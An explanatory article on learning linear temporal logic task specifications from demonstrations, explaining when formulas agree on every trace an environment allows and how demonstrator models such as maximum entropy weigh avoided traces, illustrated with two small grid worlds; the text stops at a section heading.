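# Temporal task specifications that demonstrations in one environment cannot tell apart

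## Temporal formulas, environments and demonstrations

A temporal task specification is a rule about the order and timing of events. "Reach the charger" is a simple case. "Reach the charger without touching lava on the way" is stricter, and "after getting wet, dry off before charging" depends on what happened several steps earlier. Checking whether an agent has followed such a rule requires the whole sequence of events, not just a single snapshot. Computer scientists usually write these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 to reason about programs. Engineers now also use it to monitor running systems and plan robot movements.

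Some researchers infer a formula that describes a task from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task. Demonstrations seldom single out one formula. Two formulas may agree on every recording but differ on some other sequence of events. It then matters whether that sequence is missing because the environment rules it out or because the demonstrators could have produced it but never did.

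### Why infer formulas at all

The simplest reason is that people often write them incorrectly. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked students and researchers to translate short English statements into LTL formulas. Students got 47% of the answers wrong in a written survey, and 47% wrong again in a later round where they talked through their reasoning. Researchers with prior exposure to LTL, most of whom worked at least partly in formal methods, got 28% wrong. Error rates were lower for translating formulas into English, between 15% and 24%. The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always", so that a rule meant for every moment constrained only one. These rates probably overstate how often people get everyday formulas wrong, since the surveys drew on questions that earlier participants had got wrong. Even so, 28% is high for researchers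 who use the logic in their work. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, also note that writing specifications by hand gets harder as systems grow more complex.

People can also recognise a job well done before they can do it themselves. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, by Shah, Kamath and colleagues, starts from the example of a friend who watches someone play a quest-based video game and understands what a mission involves long before playing it well. A formula expresses this pass-or-fail judgement separately from the skill of doing the task. Engineers can then build a controller from the formula, use it as a reward signal in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), or check a running system against it. On a simulated navigation task and on setting a dinner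 table, the paper's method inferred formulas more than 90% similar to the true one, measured by shared clauses.

The main alternative is to infer a reward function, a numerical score that the demonstrator supposedly tries to maximise. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, show how this can go wrong on a grid with red lava tiles and yellow charging tiles. They learned a reward from demonstrations with a standard method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and an agent that maximised it avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one charging tile but kept the reward and the discounting of later rewards the same, the highest-scoring path ran through the lava. A rule such as "never touch red" does not trade off lava against charging, so a change of layout cannot make crossing lava worthwhile.

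That advantage depends on finding the right rule, but the evidence for the rule is often one-sided, and in robotics it may consist only of successful demonstrations. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, point out that it can be unsafe to have a demonstrator spill a drink or crash into an obstacle to show what the rule forbids. If a formula only has to accept the successful demonstrations, many formulas qualify, including a trivial one that accepts everything.

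### Environments, policies and traces

A labelled environment, written M, is a Markov decision process without a reward, whose states carry labels. It has five parts:

- a finite set of states S;
- a start state s₀, which belongs to S;
- a finite set of actions A;
- a transition function δ, where δ(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the agent from state s to state s′;
- a labelling function L, which attaches to each state the basic facts that hold there, such as "red" or "yellow".

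"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The first four parts match the model that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call a probabilistic automaton. M describes what can happen and includes no goals or preferences.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions in M. It may depend on only the current state or on the whole history, and it may involve chance. An agent that follows a policy passes through a series of states, and the labels of those states, in order, form a trace. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a trace more finely, as a sequence of state-action pairs. With labels, two routes over different plain tiles count as the same trace. This loses little, because a formula about colours is either true of both routes or false of both.

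A trace is possible in M if some choice of actions can produce it from the start state with probability above zero. Every other trace is impossible in M. Whether a trace is possible depends on features of the environment, such as walls, doors and laws of motion, and not on the agent's goals.

### Specifications and the temporal operators

A specification is the set of traces that count as doing the task. It accepts every trace in the set and rejects all others. Either a temporal formula or an automaton can define such a set. A reward machine is related to an automaton but also outputs rewards as it reads labels. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) likewise identifies a specification with the set of trajectories that satisfy a formula.

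A specification can be treated as the set of traces it accepts. Requiring two tasks at once then means taking the intersection of their sets, and allowing either task means taking the union. Formulas that look different may describe the same set, and ambiguity between formulas is a problem only when their sets differ. For example, a learner does not need to choose between "it is never the case that the light is off" and "the light is always on", because both accept exactly the same traces.

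The formulas below mostly use three operators. F p, read "eventually p", holds on a trace if p holds at one or more steps. A courier satisfies F delivered by handing over the parcel at any point. G p, read "always p", holds if p holds at every step, so G(not red) holds only on traces with no red tiles. The formula p U q, read "p until q", holds if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates "until" with the household rule of no cookie until the homework is done.

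Everyday English uses "until" more loosely than the logic does. If the rule is "no cookies until the homework is done", most parents would say that a child who never does the homework and never eats a cookie has kept it. Under U the child has broken it, because the homework has to get done at some step. When Greenman and colleagues had students translate formulas into English, half of the students in one round and nine of the eleven in another missed this requirement. Some participants also wrongly believed that p must stop holding once q begins. The child may go on refusing cookies after the homework is finished.

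*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) defines "p until q", written p U q, for finite traces. A trace satisfies p U q from step i if q holds at some step j ≥ i within the trace and p holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j. If q already holds at step i, p does not have to hold at all. The other two operators, F ("eventually") and G ("always"), can be defined using U. F p is "true until p", and G p is "not eventually not p".

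The examples use finite traces unless stated otherwise. In *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, Bauer and Haslum observe that standard LTL evaluates formulas on infinite sequences, whereas a finite plan produces only a finite trace. They add that a common remedy is to pretend that the last state repeats forever. Roy and Huang instead evaluate the formula directly on the finite trace.

Switching from infinite to finite traces can change what a formula means. On an infinite trace, G F p ("always eventually p") holds when p is true infinitely often, while F G p ("eventually always p") holds when p is true at every step from some point on. A light that blinks forever satisfies G F on but violates F G on. On a finite trace with at least one step, both formulas mean "p holds at the last step". The simple formulas in the running example have the same truth value whether the trace stops at its last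 state or repeats that state forever.

### Two worlds and three candidate formulas

The running example simplifies the coloured grid of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, in which red tiles are lava, yellow tiles recharge the agent, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry the agent off. Their task is to reach yellow without touching red and, after any step on blue, to visit brown before yellow. They write it with past-time operators, evaluated at the end of a run, such as "once" (at some step so far) and "historically" (at every step so far). For a completed run, "once yellow" evaluated at the end accepts the same traces as F yellow evaluated at the start, so translating the task into F and G does not change which traces it accepts. The version here drops the brown tiles and treats blue as a colour that may or may not be forbidden.

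In World 1, the agent begins on a colourless start tile and steps to a first tile, which can be plain or red. It then either moves to the yellow goal tile or stays where it is, and the run ends. A wall blocks off a nearby blue tile. World 2 is the same but without the wall, so the first tile can also be blue. Moves never fail in either world. The traces below omit the start tile.

Three formulas compete to describe the task:

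- A = F yellow. The agent reaches yellow.
- B = A and G(not red). The agent reaches yellow and never touches red.
- C = B and G(not blue). The agent reaches yellow and touches neither red nor blue.

Each formula is stricter than the one above it, so C accepts only traces that B accepts, and B accepts only traces that A accepts. World 1 allows four traces and World 2 allows six.

| Trace | World 1 | World 2 | A | B | C |
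|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain, yellow | possible | possible | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| red, yellow | possible | possible | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| blue, yellow | impossible | possible | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| plain, plain | possible | possible | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| red, red | possible | possible | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| blue, blue | impossible | possible | rejects | rejects | rejects |

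Suppose a demonstrator works in World 1 and always walks over plain to yellow. All three formulas accept that trace. If the learner tests formulas only by whether they accept the demonstrations, a hundred repetitions of the walk rule out no more formulas than the first.

B and C differ on only one of the six traces, "blue, yellow", which World 1 never allows. No demonstrator can produce it there, even deliberately, so every recording from World 1 will satisfy both B and C or neither, however many runs there are. The difference would show only if someone removed the wall. An agent built to satisfy B could then cross blue on its way to yellow, but an agent built to satisfy C could not.

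A and B disagree on "red, yellow", which World 1 does allow. This trace is unreached, meaning that it is possible in M but the demonstrators never produced it. A single run over red to yellow, presented as a success, would rule out both B and C. Even without such a run, the absence of red from the recordings may carry some information. Stepping on red takes no more effort than stepping on plain, so a demonstrator who avoids it a hundred times in a row may well have a reason, though it could also be habit. How much to infer from the avoidance depends on the demonstrator model, which is the assumption about how a demonstrator's task produces behaviour. With this model, one can calculate how likely the recordings would be under each formula.

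The recordings look alike in both disputes because neither blue nor red ever appears in them. A learner also needs to know the layout of World 1 to tell which missing traces were impossible and which were possible but did not occur.

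## Formulas that agree on every trace an environment allows

No demonstrator in World 1 can show whether the task is B or C, because the two formulas differ only on traces that the wall rules out. Other pairs of formulas stand in the same relation, and it has an exact definition. Write Poss(M) for the set of traces possible in M. For two specifications φ and ψ, the disagreement set D(φ, ψ) contains every trace that one of them accepts and the other rejects. The two are environment-equivalent in M if D(φ, ψ) contains no trace possible in M. Put another way, they accept the same traces once everything impossible is discarded:

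φ ∩ Poss(M) = ψ ∩ Poss(M)

Matching is an equality between two sets, so if φ matches ψ and ψ matches a third specification, then φ also matches the third. The specifications therefore fall into separate classes, and every trace that M allows satisfies either all the specifications in a class or none of them.

B and C are environment-equivalent in World 1 but not in World 2, where the trace "blue, yellow" satisfies only one of them. A and B are not environment-equivalent in either world, even if no demonstrator ever steps on red, because both worlds allow "red, yellow".

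### Testing two formulas with a model checker

A model checker is a program that takes a model of a system and a formula, and decides whether every trace of the system satisfies the formula. "φ if and only if ψ" is itself a formula, and it is true on a trace exactly when φ and ψ get the same verdict. Two formulas are therefore environment-equivalent in M exactly when M satisfies "φ if and only if ψ". The check runs as follows:

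1. Negate the formula, which gives "exactly one of φ and ψ holds", and translate the result into an automaton. This automaton accepts the disagreement set.
2. Turn M into a graph, with an arrow from s to s′ whenever some action has a positive chance of leading from s to s′.
3. Run the graph and the automaton side by side, so that each combined state pairs a state of M with a state of the automaton.
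4. Search for a path from the start to a combined state where the run has ended and the automaton accepts. If no such path exists, the formulas are environment-equivalent. If one exists, its labels form a separating trace, which is a possible trace on which φ and ψ disagree.

C is stricter than B, so the negated formula is true when a trace reaches yellow, avoids red and touches blue, which satisfies B but not C. The search finds no such path in World 1. In World 2 it returns "blue, yellow". A person would have to see that trace, or be asked about it, to settle which formula is right.

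The computation needed depends far more on the formulas than on the environment. Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, note that an automaton for a finite-trace formula can be exponentially larger than the formula. The number of states in the combined graph is at most the number in M times the number in the automaton. Doubling the size of M therefore at most doubles the number of combined states, whereas each operator added to a formula can multiply it. For systems whose runs end, as they do here, Bansal and colleagues prove that model checking is PSPACE-complete. The memory required grows only polynomially with the formula, but every known method may need exponential time. Comparing two formulas is no easier in general than checking one, because checking φ is the same as comparing φ with the formula "true".

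The problem becomes exponentially harder (EXPSPACE-complete) if the system runs forever and a run counts as a success once some finite prefix satisfies the formula. This gives anyone comparing finite-trace formulas a practical reason to state when a run ends.

A loop-cutting argument for reward machines in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) carries over to specifications and limits the length of the shortest separating trace, if there is one. Suppose deterministic automata with at most u states each recognise φ and ψ. As the agent moves through M and both automata read the labels, the environment and automata together are always in one of at most |S| × u² combined states. If a path to a disagreement visits the same combined state twice, cutting out the loop leaves a path that ends in the same combined state. The shortest separating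 trace therefore has at most |S| × u² labels, or 320 for an environment of 20 states and automata of four states each. Two specifications that agree on all possible traces up to that length also agree on all longer ones.

The layout affects how much of that length a learner needs. In one task Shehab and colleagues study, an agent patrols rooms A, B, C, and D in order. When they put a hallway H between the rooms, the shortest sequence that reaches C grew from ABC to AHBHC.

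Sometimes a single known fact about M is enough to show, without a search, that φ and ψ are environment-equivalent in M. Suppose every trace possible in M satisfies a formula K. If K logically implies "φ if and only if ψ", the two are environment-equivalent in M. In World 1, K can be G(not blue), because blue is out of reach. B and C agree on every trace without blue, so they are environment-equivalent there regardless of the rest of the map. If K does not imply that φ and ψ agree, they may still be environment-equivalent, because the traces on which they differ may be impossible for reasons that K leaves out.

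In *Simplifying LTL Model Checking Given Prior Knowledge*, Duret-Lutz, Poitrenaud and Thierry-Mieg (2025) tested the use of such facts on a large benchmark derived from a 2022 model-checking competition. Even simple facts were enough to answer half of the problems without running an LTL model checker. Each problem was to decide whether a system satisfies one formula. "φ if and only if ψ" is also one formula, so the method can be used to compare φ and ψ, though the success rate could differ.

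### How many specifications each world leaves together

One can count the classes in the small worlds. The four labels (plain, red, blue and yellow) make 16 two-tile sequences. A specification can accept or reject each sequence, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 specifications. Each has a formula. The formula "plain and X yellow", where X p means "next p", describes a single sequence, and joining such formulas with "or" can describe any set of sequences.

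World 1 allows four of the 16 sequences. Two specifications are in the same class if they agree on those four, so there are 2⁴ = 16 classes. A specification can accept or reject each of the other 12 sequences without changing class, so each class contains 2¹² = 4,096 specifications. World 2 allows six sequences, which gives 2⁶ = 64 classes of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 specifications each. In World 1, even if a teacher performed all four possible runs and marked each as a pass or a fail, 4,096 specifications would still be consistent with those marks.

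Removing the wall splits the class that B and C share into four, one for each pair of verdicts on the two new traces:

| "blue, yellow" | "blue, blue" | A formula in the new class |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | rejects | B |
| rejects | rejects | C |
| accepts | accepts | B or G blue |
| rejects | accepts | C or G blue |

The last two are odd tasks, since standing in water for the whole run satisfies them. Nothing that can happen in World 1 is evidence against them, so a learner who rejects them is relying on a prior view of which tasks people set.

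Allowing more traces can split classes but never merge them. Suppose every trace possible in M is also possible in M′, and that φ and ψ are environment-equivalent in M′. Then φ and ψ agree on every trace possible in M′, including all those possible in M, so they are also environment-equivalent in M. Each class of M′ therefore lies inside a single class of M. If M′ allows some trace t that M does not, every class of M splits, because changing only whether t satisfies a specification gives another specification that is equivalent to it in M but not in M′. With a short list of candidates instead of all 65,536 specifications, some classes may not split, because no two of their members differ on a newly allowed trace.

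The proof requires M′ to allow every trace that M allows, but a renovation often opens one route and closes another. In a third world, the first tile can be plain or blue but no longer red. B and C disagree on some allowed trace, as in World 2, while A and B become environment-equivalent because they differ only on traces that contain red.

Existing methods do not always track which formulas are equivalent in a given environment. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues worked out which of 930 candidate formulas imply which others, then searched that pool. They computed the implications over all traces, so the ordering stays valid when the layout changes. Environment-equivalent candidates remain separate entries but receive the same score, because the score depends on how many demonstrations satisfy a candidate and how often random actions would. Only traces the environment allows affect either number.

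Their search starts with the strictest candidates and skips any looser one that accepts no additional demonstrations. Given a pool of A, B and C and the recordings from World 1, it would return C without scoring B, so whether water is forbidden would depend on the search order.

### Traces that are possible but have probability zero

A finite trace can be called possible if its probability is above zero, but this test is too strict for infinite traces. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, each particular sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, so no sequence would count as possible. Shehab and colleagues call an infinite run feasible if each step has a positive probability. Under their definition, every sequence of tosses is possible, including one of only tails.

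When a fair coin is tossed forever, the formulas "F heads" and "true" disagree only on the sequence in which every toss comes up tails. The environment allows that sequence, so the formulas are not environment-equivalent. But the chance that the first n tosses all come up tails is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chance of tails forever is zero. The formulas therefore agree almost surely, meaning that under every policy the probability of a trace on which they disagree is zero. The same holds for a biased coin, as long as heads has a fixed nonzero chance on each toss.

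Which notion fits depends on how the formula will be used. A safety engineer who requires every possible run to satisfy the rule will reject "F heads" and accept "true". For a planner that maximises the probability of success, the two formulas are equivalent. They no longer agree almost surely if the agent has an action that lays the coin tails up, because a policy that always does this produces tails forever with probability one.

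This problem does not arise with finite traces. If a possible finite trace lies in the disagreement set, then by definition some policy produces it with positive probability. If no such trace exists, the disagreement has probability zero under every policy. The two notions therefore coincide in Worlds 1 and 2. They also coincide if the coin is tossed only ten times, since "F heads" and "true" then differ on the run of ten tails, which has probability 1 in 1,024.

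### Why temporal operators can break the equivalence

People build large tasks out of smaller ones and may want to replace a part with an equivalent one. This is safe when the parts are combined with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the verdict of "φ and χ" on a trace depends only on the verdicts of φ and χ on that trace, so if φ and ψ agree on every possible trace, "φ and χ" and "ψ and χ" also agree. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use "and" to combine their learned rule with one the robot already has, which preserves the equivalence.

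Temporal operators do not preserve environment-equivalence. Suppose each trace in World 2 begins with the colourless start tile. The formula "not blue", with no operator in front, concerns only the first step. The start tile is never blue, so "not blue" holds on all six possible traces and is environment-equivalent to "true". But G(not blue) rejects the run that crosses blue to reach yellow, while G(true) accepts every run. The two formulas are equivalent when evaluated at the start of a run, but G also evaluates them at later steps, when the agent may be on a blue tile.

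φ and ψ are interchangeable inside larger formulas if they agree on every trace that can begin at any state the agent can reach, and not only at the start state. At any step i of a possible trace, the rest of the trace can begin at the state the agent then occupies, so φ and ψ have the same truth value at step i. The truth value of a formula built with X, F, G or U depends only on the truth values of its parts at the current and later steps, so swapping φ for ψ leaves it unchanged, however deeply the operators are nested. For finite runs, the state has to include whatever determines when the run ends, such as a step counter.

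For φ and ψ to be interchangeable inside larger formulas, they must agree on every trace that M allows from every reachable state. If they disagree on a trace that begins at a state the agent can reach in i steps, that trace can follow any route to the state, because M is Markov. M therefore allows the whole run from the start, and the formulas made by putting i copies of X in front of φ and of ψ disagree on that run.

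A model checker can also test the stronger condition, by checking G(φ if and only if ψ) instead of "φ if and only if ψ". B and C pass this test in World 1 because no reachable state there leads to blue. "Not blue" and "true" fail it in World 2 as soon as the agent steps into the water. Ordinary environment-equivalence is enough for someone who learns "deliver the parcel" and "avoid the stairs" separately and joins them with "and", but joining them as "after delivering, avoid the stairs" requires the stronger condition.

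### Logical equivalence and vacuity

*A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) defines two formulas as logically equivalent if the same traces satisfy both. Such formulas are equivalent in every environment, since their disagreement set is empty. Formulas that are equivalent in one environment are guaranteed to be logically equivalent only if that environment allows every trace. An example is a room with one tile of each colour in which the agent may start anywhere and step from any tile to any other. B and C are equivalent in World 1 but not logically equivalent, so a program that simplifies formulas by the laws of logic will never turn one into the other.

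Engineers who verify hardware and software call a related problem vacuity. A standard requirement is that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement, G(request → F acknowledge). A system that never issues a request satisfies this requirement, but the result tells engineers nothing about acknowledgements. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues identified the problem in 2001 and gave an efficient way to detect it, and Kupferman and Vardi formalised it in 2003. Commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuity after a formula passes. One reason is that a failed check comes with a counterexample, while most tools give no evidence for a pass, as *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* points out.

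*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) attributes to Beer and colleagues the definition that a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula never changes whether the system satisfies the whole formula. When the part occurs only once, checking one replacement is enough. In the example, replacing "F acknowledge" with "false" turns the requirement into G(not request). If the system still passes, the original pass was vacuous. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, similarly describes the search for vacuity as looking for properties that hold and would still hold if made stricter.

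When requests never occur, the requirement, its stricter version and "true" are all environment-equivalent. But a requirement can be environment-equivalent to "true" without being vacuous. If a system issues requests and acknowledges each one, the requirement holds on every trace, so it is environment-equivalent to "true", as is any formula that a system always satisfies. The requirement is not vacuous in this system, because G(not request) fails.

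Vacuity also concerns one verdict on the whole system, whereas environment-equivalence compares verdicts trace by trace. World 1 as a whole fails both A and B because the agent can stand on red until the run ends, but the two formulas disagree on the trace "red, yellow". A tool that compared only system-wide verdicts would miss that disagreement.

Vacuity does not always indicate a mistake. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which verification engineers did not regard every vacuity they found as a problem. A rule about water that covers several buildings will pass vacuously in the dry ones, and nobody needs to correct it. But a learner who sees only a dry building cannot tell whether the rule exists, because the recordings would look the same either way.

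### Don't-care conditions in circuit design

Circuit designers exploit the same freedom. Four wires can carry 16 bit patterns, but a circuit that displays decimal digits needs only ten of them. If the other six never occur, the designer may let each output be on or off for those inputs, whichever makes the circuit smaller. These six patterns, which designers call "don't care" conditions, leave 2⁶ = 64 acceptable functions for each output wire, just as the 12 impossible sequences of World 1 leave 4,096 specifications in each class. The counterpart in reward learning is the mask, a change to a reward function only on a given set of transitions.

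Duret-Lutz and colleagues apply the idea to temporal formulas. A model checker looks for a trace that the system can produce and that belongs to the set V of violations. If every trace of the system satisfies K, the checker may replace V with any set W that lies between two bounds:

V ∩ K ⊆ W ⊆ V ∪ (not K)

The lower bound removes every violation that K rules out, and the upper bound adds every trace that K rules out. A set W lies between these bounds exactly when it agrees with V on all traces satisfying K, so any such W is environment-equivalent to V in any system that satisfies K. The aim is to find a W with a simpler automaton. The smallest set is often a poor choice because a small set of traces can need a large automaton.

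A designer can pick the simplest option because the unused inputs will not arrive, and a model checker can do so because K is already proven for the system at hand. Someone inferring a task from demonstrations has no such assurance once the environment can change, so preferring short formulas means deciding some questions without evidence. In World 1, with the start tile left out again, "plain U yellow" belongs to the same class as B and C. It has one operator and B has four, so a learner that favours short formulas would choose it. In World 2 it rejects "blue, yellow", as C does. If the learner's vocabulary names the three colours but not plain tiles, that formula is unavailable. The learner could still use the two-operator formula "(not red) U yellow", which belongs to the same class but accepts "blue, yellow" in World 2, as B does.

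## Traces that are possible but that demonstrators never reach

A and B disagree on "red, yellow", which World 1 allows but the demonstrator never produced. Avoiding red is evidence for B only if a demonstrator carrying out A would probably have stepped on red at some point. A demonstrator model puts a number on that. It gives Pr(X | φ, M), the probability of the recordings X when the demonstrator is carrying out specification φ in environment M. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with a prior, which is how plausible φ was before anyone saw the recordings:

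Pr(φ | X, M) is proportional to Pr(φ) × Pr(X | φ, M)

### Learners that only check acceptance

Without a model of the demonstrator, a learner that checks only whether each formula accepts the demonstrations cannot tell A, B and C apart. It needs another rule for choosing among them, usually to pick the shortest formula.

The 2026 method of Fahim and colleagues takes successful and failed runs, labelled positive and negative, and looks for the smallest formula that misclassifies no more than a set fraction of them. Its input contains no transition model, so it has no information about which traces the environment allows.

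The method adds a tolerance for faulty sensors. For each recorded trace, it treats all traces that differ from it in at most k basic facts as possible corrections, and it requires the formula to classify at least one of them correctly. These corrections also need not be possible in the environment. If the basic facts are red, blue and yellow, and k is 1, the corrections of "plain, yellow" include "blue, yellow", which no run in World 1 can produce.

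Labelled failures can partly replace a demonstrator model. If someone marks "red, yellow" as a failure, this rules out A but not B or C. The method also lets users list facts that must appear in the formula. Listing "blue" eliminates B, but that information comes from the user, not from the traces.

In one test, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. Fahim and colleagues corrupted the recordings in four ways, and in three of them the method returned another rule, that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied. Cooling an empty room breaks the second rule but not the true one. Without a model of the building, a learner cannot tell whether cooling an empty room is impossible or just uncommon. The authors describe their results as preliminary.

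### A likelihood from maximum entropy

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume very little about the demonstrator. In their model, it satisfies the specification with some probability α and is otherwise as unpredictable as the environment permits. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose, among all probability distributions that meet a requirement, the one that involves no further assumptions. The derivation has five steps.

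1. Give each trace t a weight w(t), the product of the transition probabilities along it. An impossible trace has weight zero. Moves never fail in World 1, so each of its four possible traces has weight 1.
2. Let φ(t) be 1 if φ accepts t and 0 if it rejects t. The maximum-entropy distribution is Pr(t | φ) = w(t) × e^(λφ(t)) / Z. The constant λ makes the overall probability of success equal α, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
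3. Because φ(t) is either 0 or 1, the exponential is e^λ for every accepted trace and 1 for every rejected one. Write W(φ) for the total weight of the accepted traces and W(not φ) for that of the rejected ones. Then Z = e^λ × W(φ) + W(not φ).
4. Success has probability α, so e^λ × W(φ) = αZ, which leaves W(not φ) = (1 − α)Z. An accepted trace therefore has probability w(t) × α / W(φ), and a rejected trace has probability w(t) × (1 − α) / W(not φ).
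5. Divide the weights by the total weight of all traces. This turns w(t) into ρ(t), the probability that uniformly random actions produce t, and W(φ) into ρ(φ), the random satisfaction rate of φ.

The result is:

Pr(t | φ) = ρ(t) × α / ρ(φ) if φ accepts t

Pr(t | φ) = ρ(t) × (1 − α) / (1 − ρ(φ)) if φ rejects t

A perfect demonstrator is the limit in which λ grows without bound and α reaches 1. For n independent demonstrations, N of which satisfy φ, the likelihood is the product of the n terms:

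Pr(X | φ) = (product of all ρ(t)) × (α / ρ(φ))^N × ((1 − α) / (1 − ρ(φ)))^(n − N)

The first factor is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when candidates are compared. For a given α, the comparison depends only on which demonstrations satisfy each formula and how often random actions would. A formula scores well if the demonstrator consistently satisfies it and a random agent rarely would.

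Computing the random satisfaction rate exactly is hard in general (it is #P-complete, like counting the solutions to a logical formula). On the coloured grid, it took an average of 0.4 seconds per formula, using a compact encoding that combines the dynamics and the formula. From five demonstrations, the method identified exactly the intended rule, that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. It needed to compute the rate for only 172 of the 930 candidates.

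### Five runs in World 1

A random agent in World 1 steps onto plain or red with equal probability, then moves to yellow or stays put with equal probability. Each of the four possible traces therefore has probability 1/4. A accepts two of them, while B and C accept only "plain, yellow". For a perfect demonstrator who walks over plain to yellow five times, the numbers are:

| Formula | Random satisfaction rate | Probability of one such run | Probability of all five |
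|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 1/4 | 1/1,024 |
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

Five runs over plain favor task B over task A by 32 to 1. A demonstrator with task B must choose plain to succeed, while one with task A has two ways to succeed and no reason to prefer either, so has a 1 in 32 chance of choosing plain all five times. Each further run over plain doubles the ratio.

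B and C are environment-equivalent, so they stay tied however many runs the learner adds. If all three formulas start out equally plausible, five runs leave A with a probability of 1/65 and B and C with 32/65 each. A thousand runs would bring B and C to almost exactly one half each. Under this likelihood, a demonstrator's avoidance of a trace is evidence only if the trace was possible. If the same five recordings had come from World 2, where random actions satisfy B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time, they would favour C over B by 32 to 1.

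The evidence also weakens as the avoided trace gets harder to reach. Suppose random actions satisfied A 50% of the time and B 49.5% of the time, because a random agent almost never ended up on red. It would then take 345 runs instead of five for B to lead by 32 to 1. If the avoided trace is impossible, no number of runs is enough.

Some ties between formulas could be broken by another demonstration in the same world. G(not red), which does not require reaching yellow, accepts "plain, yellow" and "plain, plain", so its random satisfaction rate is 1/2, the same as A's. Five runs over plain to yellow cannot distinguish the two formulas. But World 1 allows the traces on which they disagree, so a single successful run over red would break the tie.

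Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if several nested formulas accept the same demonstrations, the strictest one scores at least as well as any other. This lets their method learn prohibitions from successes alone, but it can also cause overfitting. If a demonstrator in a larger room passed a potted plant on every run, "reach yellow by way of the plant" would outscore "reach yellow". Only the prior or the choice of candidates can prevent this. The 930 candidates in their experiment came from a small grammar over four colours, so none of them could refer to a plant.

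If demonstrators can make mistakes, the ranking of formulas depends on α, their assumed success rate. The learner might see a sixth run, over red to yellow, without being told whether it succeeded. If demonstrators never fail, B and C are now impossible. If they succeed 99% of the time, A leads B by about 4.6 to 1, but if they succeed 90% of the time, B still leads A by about 2.4 to 1. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate α separately for each formula, as the share of demonstrations it accepts, which here puts B ahead by about 1.4 to 1. They also assume that demonstrators do at least as well as random agents. Without that assumption, their score would be the same for a formula and its negation.

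### Demonstrators who save effort

Chou and colleagues assume that demonstrators minimise a cost, such as path length, while satisfying the formula. Any lower-cost path that respects the known constraints, such as the laws of motion, must then violate the true formula, since otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. The learner uses these paths in place of recorded failures. It proposes a formula, searches for a path that satisfies it and has a lower cost than the demonstration, and rejects the formula if it finds one.

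How many formulas remain possible after the demonstrations depends on how well the demonstrator plans. In one example, a demonstrator must visit region 1 and then region 2, and gives two demonstrations. If the demonstrator only has to satisfy the formula, and may choose a wasteful plan as long as each movement in it is efficient, then every formula that accepts both paths remains possible, including "true" and "visit region 1 or region 2".

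If the demonstrator instead always finds the shortest path overall, "visit region 1 or region 2" is ruled out, because visiting only one region would have been shorter. "Visit both, in any order" is harder to eliminate. One of the two demonstrations follows the shortest path for that formula, so it contains no evidence about order. The other is longer than an unordered task would require, which shows that the order matters. With only the uninformative demonstration, the ordered and unordered formulas would both remain, because their shortest paths are equally long.

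Chou and colleagues also define an intermediate assumption, spec-optimality, under which the demonstrator does not detour to enter or avoid a region unless the task requires it. The learner tests this by considering small changes to the demonstrated path. Chou and colleagues prove that every formula that remains possible under global optimality also remains possible under spec-optimality, and that every formula that remains possible under spec-optimality also does so when the demonstrator only has to satisfy the formula.

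Equal costs also mattered in a task where a robot arm had to press a faucet button, grasp a cup and bring it to a customer. One candidate formula would have let the arm visit the button and the cup in either order. From one starting position, going to the cup first had a lower cost, which showed that the candidate was too loose. From the other, swapping the order did not lower the cost, so that demonstration gave no reason to reject the candidate. Both demonstrations also passed through a region where the arm could have handed over the cup. The learned formula did not mention this region, partly because passing through it added no cost.

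Chou and colleagues test only whether the demonstrated path is optimal, so their model gives a different answer from maximum entropy in World 1. If every step has the same weight, "plain, yellow" is an optimal path for each of A, B and C, so all three remain possible after any number of runs. Maximum entropy favours B over A by 32 to 1 on the same five recordings because it also accounts for how often an indifferent demonstrator would have chosen red.

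If plain tiles were slow gravel and red tiles a smooth shortcut, "red, yellow" would satisfy A at a lower cost, and Chou and colleagues' learner would reject A after one run. It still couldn't tell B from C, because World 1 has no blue path to compare. The cost difference needed to reject a specification depends on how careful the demonstrator is. For the robot arm, they allowed human demonstrations to cost up to 1.7 times the optimum, so a path counted as forbidden only if it cost less than about 59% of the demonstrated one.

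### Counting violations

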